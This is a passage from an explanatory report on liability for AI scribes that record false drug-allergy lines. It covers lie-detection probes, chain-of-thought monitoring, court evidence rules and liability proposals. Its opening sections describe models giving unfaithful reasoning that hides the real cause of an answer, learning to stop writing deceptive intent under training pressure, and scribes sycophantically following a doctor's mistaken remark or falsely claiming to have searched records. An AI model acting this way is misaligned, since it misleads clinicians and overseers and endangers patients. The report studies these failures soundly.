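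A language model that read the reasoning of Cooney and colleagues' trained models had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, much higher than the other detectors. But they had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which gave this method an advantage. In their hidden-goal tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues similarly kept only lies that a monitor had recognised from the reasoning. Their probes did not see that reasoning, but these tests don't show how well the probes would detect lies that the reasoning doesn't reveal.

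A model's written reasoning can omit the real cause of its answer because the model does not have to write down everything that influences it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then leaned towards (A) on new questions and gave plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. Shi and colleagues attribute such explanations to training that rewarded reasoning for sounding plausible rather than for describing what the model had done. An AI scribe that recorded no allergies because of a doctor's mistaken remark might similarly explain that it had found none in the record.

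Training can also make the reasoning less revealing. If developers penalise a model for writing that it intends to mislead, it may learn to stop writing this without changing what it does. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite several cases in which developers accidentally applied training pressure to a model's reasoning. Smith and colleagues add that future models may do more of their reasoning without writing it out, or in a form that people cannot read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends monitoring written reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warns that the opportunity to monitor it may be fragile. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

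When a model explicitly admits in its reasoning that a statement is false, that is good evidence that it represented the truth, but the lack of such an admission is poor evidence that it did not.

### What an investigator could establish in the allergy case

| Variant | Best starting point | What it could establish | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: nothing in the record, and the model invented the line | The saved input | The truth was not available | Whether the model's activations marked the line as a guess |
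| B: the record listed the allergy, and the model agreed with the doctor | Repeated drafts with and without the doctor's remark | The truth was available, and the remark changed the output | Whether the model still represented the allergy as real |
| C: the model claimed to have checked pharmacy records | The list of tools and the log of searches | The claim was false, and the input may have shown this | Whether the model represented the lack of a search |

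Researchers can tell variant A from variant B by checking the saved input, without studying the model's internals. If the allergy was not in the input, the model did not have that information. Semantic entropy might support that conclusion if the model's answers varied in meaning, but could not refute it if they all repeated the stock phrase.

A probe might still help in variant A. Al Zami and colleagues' comparison of known and unknowable questions suggests a way to test whether the model represented its own lack of information. If it did, the output would be closer to an allergy entry made by the ward clerk who knows that nobody has asked the patient. No court has treated a model's activations as evidence of such knowledge, and the detector worked clearly on only half of the models tested.

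For variant B, an investigator could generate 50 drafts with the doctor's remark and 50 without it. If the allergy appeared in 49 of the drafts without the remark and two of those with it, the remark almost certainly caused the error. The model may have kept representing the allergy as real and written the opposite, taken the remark as a correction to the record, or paid less attention to the record once the remark gave it an answer. These different failures would produce the same output, but a well-tested probe might distinguish them. The antibiotic question might too, if the investigator asked it with the doctor's remark still in the conversation.

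Showing that the model was trying to deceive the doctor would take a further experiment. The investigator could vary what the prompt implied about the doctor, for example by stating that the doctor would check the draft against the allergy list before signing. A model that was trying to deceive should behave differently when the attempt was bound to fail, whereas one that had simply learned to agree might write the same line. Even a change in behaviour would not be conclusive, because mentioning the check could lead the model to read the list.

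In variant C, the log shows that no search took place. If the model's input included that log, the investigator can open a fresh copy of the conversation and ask the model which records it has consulted. The answer "only the hospital record" would show that the truth was available to the model.

Of the four methods, only behavioural comparison has substantial results on clinical material in the studies described here. Chen and colleagues used it on drug names, and Geduk and colleagues used it to measure how often a suggested diagnosis displaced a correct one. Farquhar and colleagues included biomedical questions in their tests of semantic entropy, but answering a short question is very different from drafting a note from a long record. None of the probe studies reports validation on clinical notes. They mainly used trivia, exam questions, role-play, political questions, computer tasks and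 models with artificial secrets.

A suitable test would not be hard to design. Researchers could collect several hundred draft notes that all contain the line "no known drug allergies". In some, the patient would have no known allergies. In others, the record would not mention allergies, or would list one that a doctor's remark contradicted. A probe would have to distinguish all three groups in notes from hospitals whose data was not used to train it, without the model being told to lie. The researchers would also need the model's activations. Outsiders can get these for open-weight models, but they need the vendor's cooperation for the commercial models behind many clinical products.

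## Would such a finding work as evidence in court?

Suppose the patient in variant B sues the vendor. To help show that a safer design was feasible, the patient's lawyer wants to prove that the model contained information about the penicillin allergy when it drafted "no known drug allergies". The lawyer has to secure the evidence before a company deletes it, then convince a judge that the method behind it is reliable enough for jurors to hear about.

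### What has to survive

An expert who wants to rerun the draft needs to rebuild the conditions in which the model wrote it.

| What to preserve | Why the expert needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version | Two versions sold under one product name can answer the same prompt differently |
| The system instructions and note template | They may have required an allergy line |
| The full input | It shows whether the model received the allergy and the doctor's remark |
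| The sampling settings | They control how randomly the model picks each token |
| The logs | They hold the original draft, any searches, and the doctor's edits |

The input is the easiest of these to get wrong. Hospital staff will probably update the allergy list after the anaphylaxis, so the current chart can't prove what the model received. The chart's audit trail records when staff made each entry, so it can show what the chart contained when the model ran. The lawyer also needs the prompt that the software sent, because it may have included only part of the chart. If the prompt left out the allergy list, the model invented the line, as in variant A, and the fault lies in how the vendor connected the model to the chart.

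Even with everything on this list, the expert may not get the same draft again. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, and small rounding differences in the hardware can change the text even when random sampling is turned off. The expert should therefore generate many drafts and report how often each result appears.

The hospital has the chart, the scribe's vendor has the template, and a third company may have the model. According to the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI normally kept outputs for 30 days when it served paying customers through its API, which lets other companies build on its models. A patient who took six weeks to find a lawyer would be too late to obtain that copy. Some vendors that handle medical records arrange for the model developer to keep nothing, which protects patients' privacy but leaves the vendor's logs as the only record of what the model received.

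The lawyer should therefore write to all three at once and tell them to stop deleting data. In federal court, a company's duty to preserve evidence begins when it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If data is then permanently lost because the company didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge order measures to repair the harm. The judge can tell jurors to assume that the missing data was unfavourable only if the company meant to keep it from the other side. A vendor that replaced its model on schedule, before anyone told it about the injury, has normally done nothing wrong.

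A developer may still have a copy of a model it has withdrawn from sale, so the lawyer should ask. If it doesn't, the expert could test the successor, but a correct answer from a newer model is weak evidence of what the old one could do. The vendor's saved test results for the old version may be better evidence than any new experiment. To find them, the lawyer needs to know which version the hospital was using, which is one reason Mello advises hospitals to record it.

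### What courts have ordered OpenAI to keep and hand over

The most detailed rulings on ChatGPT's records come from a New York copyright case that newspapers and authors brought against OpenAI. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve all its output logs, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, says that by May OpenAI still had not said whether it would do this without an order. She directed it to preserve and segregate every output log it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law required the deletion. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein left that order in place in June.

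OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, 2025. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025) explain in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that the parties negotiated this, and that OpenAI must still retain the logs it had already set aside. The agreement excluded requests from the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

Those dates could matter in the health cases. Scott Winters had his pulmonary embolism in July 2025, so if he deleted any chats that summer, OpenAI may still have them. Bowen Wan died in February 2026, months after the duty ended. A court would still have to decide whether people in other lawsuits can use logs that OpenAI set aside for this one.

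OpenAI also had to hand over logs. Wang ordered it to produce a de-identified sample of 20 million from the tens of billions it keeps in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI had offered to search for conversations involving the plaintiffs' work and produce only those. Wang refused the offer, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) adds that these dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles.

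A patient's lawyer could similarly request drafts from before and after the vendor added an allergy check. A large drop in false allergy lines afterwards would suggest that the earlier product had a fault and that the vendor could fix it. Federal courts, unlike California courts in strict liability cases, generally don't allow a fix made after the injury as proof of a defect. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, the law professor Matthew Sag says he "absolutely" expects similar requests for logs in suits over harmful outputs.

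The patient can agree to release their own records, so privacy is more of an obstacle to obtaining other patients' notes, which the lawyer needs to show a pattern. US health privacy rules allow disclosure under a court order or a suitable protective order, and the hospital can remove names first. But an expert can't tell whether the allergy line in an anonymised draft is true without the matching allergy list, so the hospital would have to supply that too.

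A user's death doesn't necessarily keep their chats private. *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (The News International, 2026) reports that a federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the shooter's conversations confidential and ordered the company to release them with most redactions removed. The shooting, in British Columbia in February 2026, killed eight victims.

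### Access to the model itself

These orders cover logs and documents, which are enough for some purposes. A probe also needs the model's activations, so someone has to run the original weights. The vendor will object that the weights are a trade secret worth far more than the lawsuit.

In California the vendor could cite *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992). People suing over a tyre failure wanted the company's rubber formulas, and an appeals court refused to order their disclosure because the plaintiffs had not shown that they needed them to prove their claims. The patient has a similar problem, since no element of the product liability claim depends on what the model represented.

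A supervised test would be a more modest request. Federal Rule 34 lets one side ask to test or sample the other's electronic information. The vendor's engineers could run the archived model on agreed prompts while both sides' experts watched, then hand over only the drafts and activations and keep the weights. To check that the engineers had loaded the right model, the patient's expert could include inputs whose original drafts the hospital still has, and see whether the new drafts resembled them.

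### Whether a judge would let jurors hear it

In federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side calling an expert to show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jurors, the testimony rests on sufficient facts, the methods are reliable, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed factors judges can use to assess a method. A replayed prompt does fairly well on these factors, but a probe reading does badly on most of them.

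| *Daubert* factor | Probe reading | Replayed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Can others test it? | Yes, if they have the activations | Yes, if they have the model and the input |
| Have researchers published it? | Yes, but without validation on clinical notes | Yes, including on medical questions |
| Does it have a known error rate? | Only in laboratory tests | The expert can calculate the chance variation |
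| Do standards control its use? | No agreed threshold or procedure | None, but the two sides can agree on one |
| Do specialists generally accept it? | No | Probably, as proof that the truth was available |

The probe's biggest weakness is that nobody has measured how often it errs on this scribe's notes, which a judge would want to know. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that their training data is largely artificial and that only 5.5% of the examples include a model's reasoning.

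Courts have faced a similar problem with lie detection in people. In *United States v. Semrau* (2012), a psychologist charged with health care fraud offered a brain-scan test as evidence that he had billed honestly. A federal appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude it. Researchers had published tests of the technique, but nobody knew its error rate outside the laboratory, and the psychologist's own test differed from theirs. A vendor's lawyer could make almost the same objections to a probe that nobody has tested on clinical notes.

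The main ChatGPT injury suits are in California's state courts, where a probe would face a stricter test. Under *People v. Kelly* (1976), a new scientific technique needs general acceptance among the relevant scientists. A probe would probably fail that test for now, because Smith, Chughtai and Nanda doubt that researchers can label enough examples of deception to test a detector properly. The lawyer could argue that *Kelly* doesn't apply to a replay, because running a product again under controlled conditions is an ordinary experiment.

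The replay's uncertainty can be measured. In the earlier example, 49 of 50 drafts were correct without the doctor's remark and two of 50 were correct with it. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rates are at least 89% without the remark and at most 14% with it. These figures don't account for the risk that the rebuilt prompt differs from the original. Courts generally require an experiment that recreates an event to use substantially similar conditions, so a missing template or the wrong model version could lead a court to exclude the replay.

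The vendor should also ask how many prompts the expert tried. An expert who tests 40 neutral wordings and presents only the one that worked best has produced a misleading result, even if each run was genuine. The two sides can avoid this dispute by agreeing in advance on the wording and the number of runs.

A reliable finding may still be excluded. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to help the jurors decide something, and the vendor would argue that they don't have to decide what the model represented. Federal judges can also exclude evidence under Rule 403 if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. Jurors who heard that "the AI knew" might punish the vendor as if an executive had known. A judge could reasonably admit the replay to show that a safer output was feasible but exclude the probe.

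### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly covers an expert who relies on AI, but it is less clear whether it covers AI output that a lawyer offers without an expert. A committee of judges and lawyers that advises on the federal evidence rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The new rule would apply Rule 702's reliability tests to such output. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee used an example from malpractice law, in which an AI diagnostic report concludes that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

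The proposal has stalled. The public could comment on it from August 2025 to February 2026, and the committee met in May to consider the responses. Furman explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the members revised the text but chose to consult technology experts before publishing it again. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission by LCJ, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers. Bloomberg Law estimated in May, in *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), that no version could take effect for more than three years. More recently, in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, Law360 described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

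Even if the rule took effect, it would change little for the patient's lawyer, who would call an expert anyway. It shouldn't apply to the false allergy line, because the lawyer offers that line to show what the software wrote, not as an opinion for jurors to accept. The rule might well apply if the lawyer asked the chatbot whether it had known about the allergy and offered the answer as proof. The revised text would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced that answer, which would be hard to do.

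The committee's draft note is still a useful checklist. In it, the committee tells judges to consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce the output. Judges should also ask whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the developer validated it in similar circumstances. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, although validation studies with a low error rate could overcome that problem. A probe would need such studies on clinical notes.

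### What a flag would prove

If a judge admitted a probe reading, jurors would need to know how much it proves. That depends on how common knowing falsehoods are, which nobody has measured. The figures below are illustrative and assume a detector that catches 90% of knowingly false statements and wrongly flags 5% of other false statements.

| Out of 1,000 false statements | If 2% are knowing | If 30% are knowing |
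|---|---|---|
| Knowing falsehoods | 20 | 300 |
| Knowing falsehoods that the detector flags | 18 | 270 |
| Other errors that the detector flags | 49 | 35 |
| Chance that a flagged statement was knowing | 18 of 67, or 27% | 270 of 305, or 89% |

Most civil claims require proof that something is more likely than not, or a probability above 50%. If 2% of false statements are knowing, a flag from this detector leaves the probability well below 50%, even though the detector sounds accurate. If 30% are knowing, a flag raises it well above 50%, and would probably also meet the "clear and convincing" standard that California uses for punitive damages. That standard has no official number, but judges who assign one often choose about 75%. With this detector, a flag raises the probability above 50% when more than about 5% of false statements are knowing, and above 75% when more than about 14% are.

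The lawyer would argue for the higher base rate because the allergy was in the model's input. In this example, that fact raises the odds of a knowing falsehood slightly more than a flag from the detector does. Going from 2% to 30% multiplies the odds by 21, while a flag multiplies them by 18. The lawyer can use a saved prompt to prove that the allergy was in the input, which requires no neural network research.

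Combining the two may also count the same evidence twice. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on statements that contradict the context, so a probe might react to the contradiction between the draft and the allergy list even if the model had overlooked the list. The relevant false alarm rate is the rate for such innocent mistakes, which could be much higher than 5%. If it were 20%, a flag at the 30% base rate would mean a 66% chance of a knowing falsehood. That is enough for an ordinary civil claim but probably not for punitive damages.

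A vendor could use the same arithmetic in its defence. At the 30% base rate, with the original 5% false alarm rate, a false statement that the detector did not flag would have only about a 4% chance of having been made knowingly.

A court might not allow either side to present these percentages. In *People v. Collins* (1968), California's Supreme Court overturned a robbery conviction after a prosecutor multiplied invented probabilities for details such as a blonde ponytail and a yellow car. A 30% base rate with no data behind it is open to the same objection. Even if a finding about the model were certain, it would not justify punitive damages, which depend on what the company's leaders knew or did.

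### What a lawyer can prove more easily

The lawyer has three simpler kinds of proof, and each helps with a different part of the case.

| Proof | Legal question it helps answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The allergy was in the record and in the model's input | Could the doctor have caught the error, and could the software have checked for it? | Whether the model used the information |
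| A neutral prompt gives the right answer | Was a safer output feasible, and did the remark cause the error? | What the model represented when it wrote the false line |
| The vendor's tests or complaints had shown the fault | Did the company know, or should it have warned doctors? | Whether the same fault caused this injury |

The first needs only the chart's audit trail and the saved prompt, while the second needs the original model or something very close to it. Neither shows that anyone at the vendor knew about the problem, so the lawyer also needs the vendor's internal documents.

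A test report, an email to the sales team or the minutes of a release meeting can show who knew about the fault and when. The federal rules generally exempt an employee's statements about their work from the hearsay rule when the lawyer uses them against the company. The hearsay rule normally bars using out-of-court statements to prove that what they assert is true. A complaint from another hospital is also admissible to show that the vendor had notice of the fault, even if some of it was inaccurate, as long as it described a similar enough problem.

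Courts can order companies to hand over personal documents. In the copyright case, Wang's March 2026 order covered portions of a journal kept by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes another part of the order, in which she found that the witness OpenAI chose to testify on its behalf "was not sufficiently or properly prepared". This kind of testimony could be especially useful to a patient because Federal Rule 30(b)(6) requires the company's witness to give the information reasonably available to the whole organisation. The witness can't just answer that another team handled the allergy tests. But the testimony shows what the company can find out now, and to prove fraud, the lawyer still has to show what a particular person knew before the patient was injured.

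The patient's lawyer won't be able to get some documents. Federal law protects certain reports that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations, and California protects the records of hospital peer review committees, so a hospital's own investigation of the false line may be confidential. A vendor might claim privilege over tests that its lawyers commissioned. That privilege protects communications with the lawyers but not the underlying facts, so the patient's lawyer can still ask the engineers whether they had seen the software contradict an allergy list before the hospital bought the software.

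## What rules could assign liability without settling what the model knew?

Under strict product liability, an injured patient does not need evidence about a model's internals but still has to prove a defect and connect it to the injury. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted in Medical Brief, expects patients to have trouble learning how a product works, proposing a reasonable alternative design and proving that the AI caused the harm. He adds that hospitals and vendors may blame each other or have contracts that already shift the cost. Proposals for solving these problems differ mainly in who would pay and what the patient would have to prove.

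### Judging the people behind the software

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin assume that current AI systems have no intentions. They warn that companies could escape rules about intention by using software instead of people. To prevent this, they would apply objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability, to the people and companies that design, deploy and use AI. Under this approach, a hospital that replaced a ward clerk with a program would owe its patients as much care as before.

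Defamation is one of Ayres and Balkin's main examples. The actual malice rule exists so that fear of a lawsuit doesn't stop people from discussing public affairs, but a program has no such fear. They would therefore treat a chatbot that defames someone as a badly designed product, not as a reckless journalist. For copyright, they would ask whether a company had taken reasonable steps to reduce infringement across all its outputs, instead of litigating each output separately.

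Under this approach, liability in the allergy case depends on what a careful vendor would have done about false allergy lines. That vendor would have let the allergy line stay blank (variant A) and built in automatic checks against the allergy list (B) and the search log (C), which are also the safer designs in a product liability claim. The vendor's knowledge still matters in variant D, because a careful company acts on its own test results.

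Under an objective standard, what counts as reasonable care can still depend on whether a model guessed or overrode the right answer, because a careful vendor would respond differently to those two faults. A more practical concern is that someone has to prove what reasonable care requires. Mark Walters lost his defamation suit against OpenAI partly because he offered no evidence of what it required, and an objective standard would not have supplied that evidence.

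### Barring the excuse of autonomy

California has adopted a narrower rule, AB 316. Since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law applies to doctors and hospitals as well as vendors. Utah passed a similar rule for its consumer protection laws in 2024. A business accused of violating them cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement.

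AB 316 creates no new liability. The patient must still prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for suing, and defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and how much others were at fault. In variant B, the vendor could not argue that the model acted autonomously in agreeing with the doctor, but it could still blame the doctor's remark. In variant C, the hospital could not argue that the software autonomously produced the false claim about pharmacy records. The law would make almost no difference in variant D, where the case centres on the vendor's own test results.

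A defendant could try to revive the same excuse by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the model writing this. That argument should fail for invented or sycophantic allergy lines, because researchers and vendors have known about both problems for years. It might work for a new kind of behaviour. The statute also may not help Scott Winters or Sam Nelson's parents, since both injuries happened in 2025 and California courts normally presume that a new statute does not apply to past events.

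### Europe's presumptions

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for defects without requiring the patient to prove fault. It expressly includes software and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A vendor cannot exclude its liability to the patient by contract or reduce it because a doctor was also careless, although it can seek a contribution from the doctor afterwards.

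A patient who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The directive then lets the patient rely on several presumptions, all of which the vendor can try to rebut.

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes | Where it might help |
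|---|---|---|
| The vendor failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | D, if the vendor withholds its allergy tests |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | A, if such a rule required the software to flag missing data |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury | Defect | C, where the software reported a search it could not make |
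| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of injury | Causation | Any variant, once the patient has established a defect |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | B, if only the model's internals could explain the error |

The last presumption most closely fits the problem of what a model knew. The directive's preamble gives an example of excessive difficulty in which the patient could prove the causal link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. In variant B, the patient may not need the presumption, because repeated drafts with and without the doctor's remark could show the cause. If the vendor had deleted the model, the presumption would matter much more.

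A rule that lets patients show only that a defect is likely will help them more in some countries than in others. German civil courts normally require a judge to be convinced of a fact, so the rule substantially eases a patient's burden there. It may add little in Ireland, where courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities.

The directive also has a gap that vendors will probably try to use. Under its preamble, information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), a case under the old directive, a reader had a toxic skin reaction after following an Austrian newspaper column's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. OpenAI could compare a chatbot's general advice to that column. The comparison is weaker for an AI scribe, because the false line comes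 from a failure in software designed to process that patient's data.

Manufacturers can also avoid liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes this defence. The test is objective, so it doesn't matter whether anyone at the vendor had that knowledge. A vendor could hardly use this defence for fabricated allergy lines in 2027.

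Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. A directive does not normally bind private companies until it becomes national law, so a patient in a country that missed the deadline would have to rely on the old rules. Courts would interpret those rules in line with the new ones as far as they could. The old rules also continue to cover a scribe already on sale before the deadline, but a substantial update after that date, such as a new underlying model, would probably bring the scribe under the new rules.

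The directive leaves claims against doctors to national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. The proposal would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

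Even if the directive had passed, it would have done little for the patient in the allergy case, whose doctor read a false line and then prescribed the penicillin. Berz (2026) writes in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that the proposal was based on the view that cases where a clinician acts on AI advice raise no distinctive difficulties. She thinks this view overlooks real complications, because clinicians may be unable to interrogate the AI's recommendations.

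### Moving responsibility away from doctors

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants the law to shift liability towards vendors and hospitals. Its October 2026 brief gives physicians, developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The brief also opposes contract clauses that make customers cover a vendor's losses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

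In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. It would hold hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible for harmful errors if they had required the use of a specific product.

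Parts of this appear in an earlier AMA policy, which Nashville Medical News describes. The policy assigns liability to whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm, and it requires developers of autonomous clinical AI to accept liability for misdiagnoses. At least one company, Digital Diagnostics, has welcomed that requirement. It sells LumineticsCore, an autonomous diagnostic system, and says it has advocated and practised such accountability for years. A company whose product does one narrow, well-tested task can price the liability risk much more easily than the maker of a general chatbot.

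The new policy's protection would depend on the phrase "as intended". Vendors write the instructions for their products, and a scribe's instructions will almost certainly tell the doctor to check every draft before signing it. A doctor who missed a false allergy line might then have failed to use the product as intended, and would lose the protection in the cases where it was needed. A legislature could avoid this by defining a reasonable check itself.

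If it did, the variants would probably have different outcomes. The AMA's example is a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, where the physician may be unable to verify the inputs. Variant C is similar, because the software falsely reported a check that the doctor couldn't see. In variant B, the allergy was in the record and the doctor introduced the mistake, so the doctor has a poor claim to protection. Variant A is in between, because the record didn't contain the information but the patient might have been able to provide it if asked. If the hospital had required doctors to use the scribe, it would share responsibility in all three variants.

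Patients have reason to worry about who would compensate them in the doctor's place. In the earlier California example, the patient had $2 million in economic losses and $3 million in non-economic losses, the doctor was 60% at fault, and the patient collected $3.67 million. If a new law protected the doctor from liability but jurors could still assign the doctor 60% of the fault, the vendor would owe all of the economic loss but only 40% of the non-economic loss, and the patient would get $3.2 million. If jurors had to leave the doctor out when dividing fault, the vendor would owe the full $5 million, and the patient would be better off than before, provided that the vendor could pay. The AMA's plan therefore needs compulsory insurance.

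Developers can object that they don't control what a doctor tells the software or how a hospital configures it. A doctor can also often prevent an allergy injury more easily than anyone else, by asking the patient, and shielding doctors from liability would weaken their incentive to ask. Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI devices and avoid monitoring requirements that ignore a product's actual risk.

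Physicians do not all agree. At an AMA panel covered by Medical Economics, one speaker said doctors should understand that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" and asked for mandatory transparency from developers. This position is probably closer to current American law than the November policy is.

Berz proposes a more modest shift for England. Under the *Bolam* test, an English doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, and under *Bolitho* that opinion must also be logical. Berz would keep these tests but look at two kinds of transparency: the information available before a hospital adopts a tool, and the information the doctor receives with each output to help interpret it. A doctor would have no duty to use or follow the AI without both kinds of transparency and institutional endorsement, however good its statistics.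 The people who design, approve and endorse the system would have to justify more of the result, although the clinician would remain legally accountable for the final decision.

Berz's treatment of missing evidence is more useful for the allergy case. She argues that English courts may already draw adverse inferences when a party fails to preserve or disclose information within its control, and that a defendant should not benefit from opacity. Suppose a hospital kept the signed note but not the prompt, so nobody can tell variant A from variant B. A court could infer that the allergy was in the input without making any finding about the model's internal state. The US federal rule on lost electronic data would help the patient less, because it requires proof of intent. Berz writes about diagnostic systems, but her argument seems at least as strong for a scribe, because saving a prompt is easy.

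### Protection in exchange for disclosure

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, a federal bill that would protect AI developers from civil suits when a professional, such as a doctor, uses their product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical information about the model, tell professionals about its known limitations and failures, and update this information within 30 days of discovering a new failure. The protection would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct.

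A vendor that published its rate of false allergy lines would probably be protected in variants A and B. In variant C, protection would depend on whether the vendor had disclosed that the software made false claims about searches. A vendor that hid its test results, as in variant D, would lose the protection. The bill would not protect a company like OpenAI in the cases of Winters, Nelson and Bowen Wan, who used the chatbot without a professional in between.

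This arrangement rewards honesty about known faults and requires no theory of what a model knows. But the doctor would remain liable for a fault the vendor had merely described. In the California example, the patient would collect $2.47 million from the doctor and nothing from the vendor, $1.2 million less than under current law. If Congress passed both the developers' shield and the doctors' shield, many patients could sue only the hospital.

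### Compensation without fault, and insurance

A no-fault scheme pays injured patients from a common fund without requiring them to show that anyone did wrong. Søren Holm and colleagues argued in 2021 that medical AI strengthens the case for such schemes, partly because AI makes fault harder to establish. Sweden's patient insurance pays for injuries that an experienced specialist could have avoided. New Zealand compensates people injured by medical treatment and, in exchange, bars them from suing for compensation.

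Either scheme would probably treat variants A, B and C alike. The patient would have to show that the penicillin caused the anaphylaxis and that the injury was not an ordinary risk of proper treatment. Knowledge can still matter in New Zealand, which allows claims for exemplary (punitive) damages. Its Supreme Court held in 2010 that these require intentional or consciously reckless wrongdoing. A patient in variant D might therefore receive compensation from the fund and also sue the vendor over what its executives knew.

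No-fault schemes work less well when it's unclear whether treatment caused the injury, as with Winters and Wan. A fund would face the same dispute about causation as a court. It would also have to decide whether a chatbot's advice counts as medical treatment, a question New Zealand's scheme was not written to address.

A fund can also weaken vendors' incentive to prevent errors. Suppose two of the 100 dangerous notes in the earlier million-note example each injure a patient, at an average cost of $1 million. A levy of $2 a note would cover the injuries, but if every vendor paid the same $2, a careful one would gain nothing from doing better. Tying the levy to each vendor's record would give vendors a strong reason to compare drafts with the allergy list. At $200 an hour, the 82 hours of doctors' time for that check would cost $16,400, or less than two cents a note.

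Liability insurers can create the same incentive by charging careless vendors more, and to set a premium they need to know only how often injuries occur and how much they cost. New products have little claims history, however, so early premiums are partly guesswork, and some insurers may prefer not to cover the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies.

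Utah is the main testing ground. In January 2026, the state announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for common long-term medicines. The pilot excludes some riskier drugs, and doctors review the first renewals in each class before the software acts alone. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, is quoted in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) as the source for the claims that Doctronic has obtained malpractice insurance and that Utah is considering shared liability. He thinks the policy may be a sign that more technology companies will accept some of the liability.

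If Doctronic's software renewed a penicillin prescription because it had recorded "no known drug allergies", the patient could sue the company without a doctor's signature complicating the claim. The company's insurer would normally pay for a negligent error, whether the software had invented that entry or contradicted the patient's record. Prescription renewals are an easy place to start because the patient has usually taken the drug before. A similar policy for a chatbot that answers any medical question would be far harder to price.

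Anderson also describes a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be accountable for them. Doctronic's insurance fits the AMA's long-standing demand that developers of autonomous AI accept liability, but it has not persuaded doctors to support autonomous prescribing. A resolution submitted to the AMA's 2026 annual meeting sought model laws against substituting AI for a prescriber.

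### Whether a known falsehood deserves a heavier penalty

All of these rules can be used to decide who compensates the patient without classifying the output as fabricated or knowingly false. A legislature could still add a heavier penalty when a product repeatedly contradicts information it holds.

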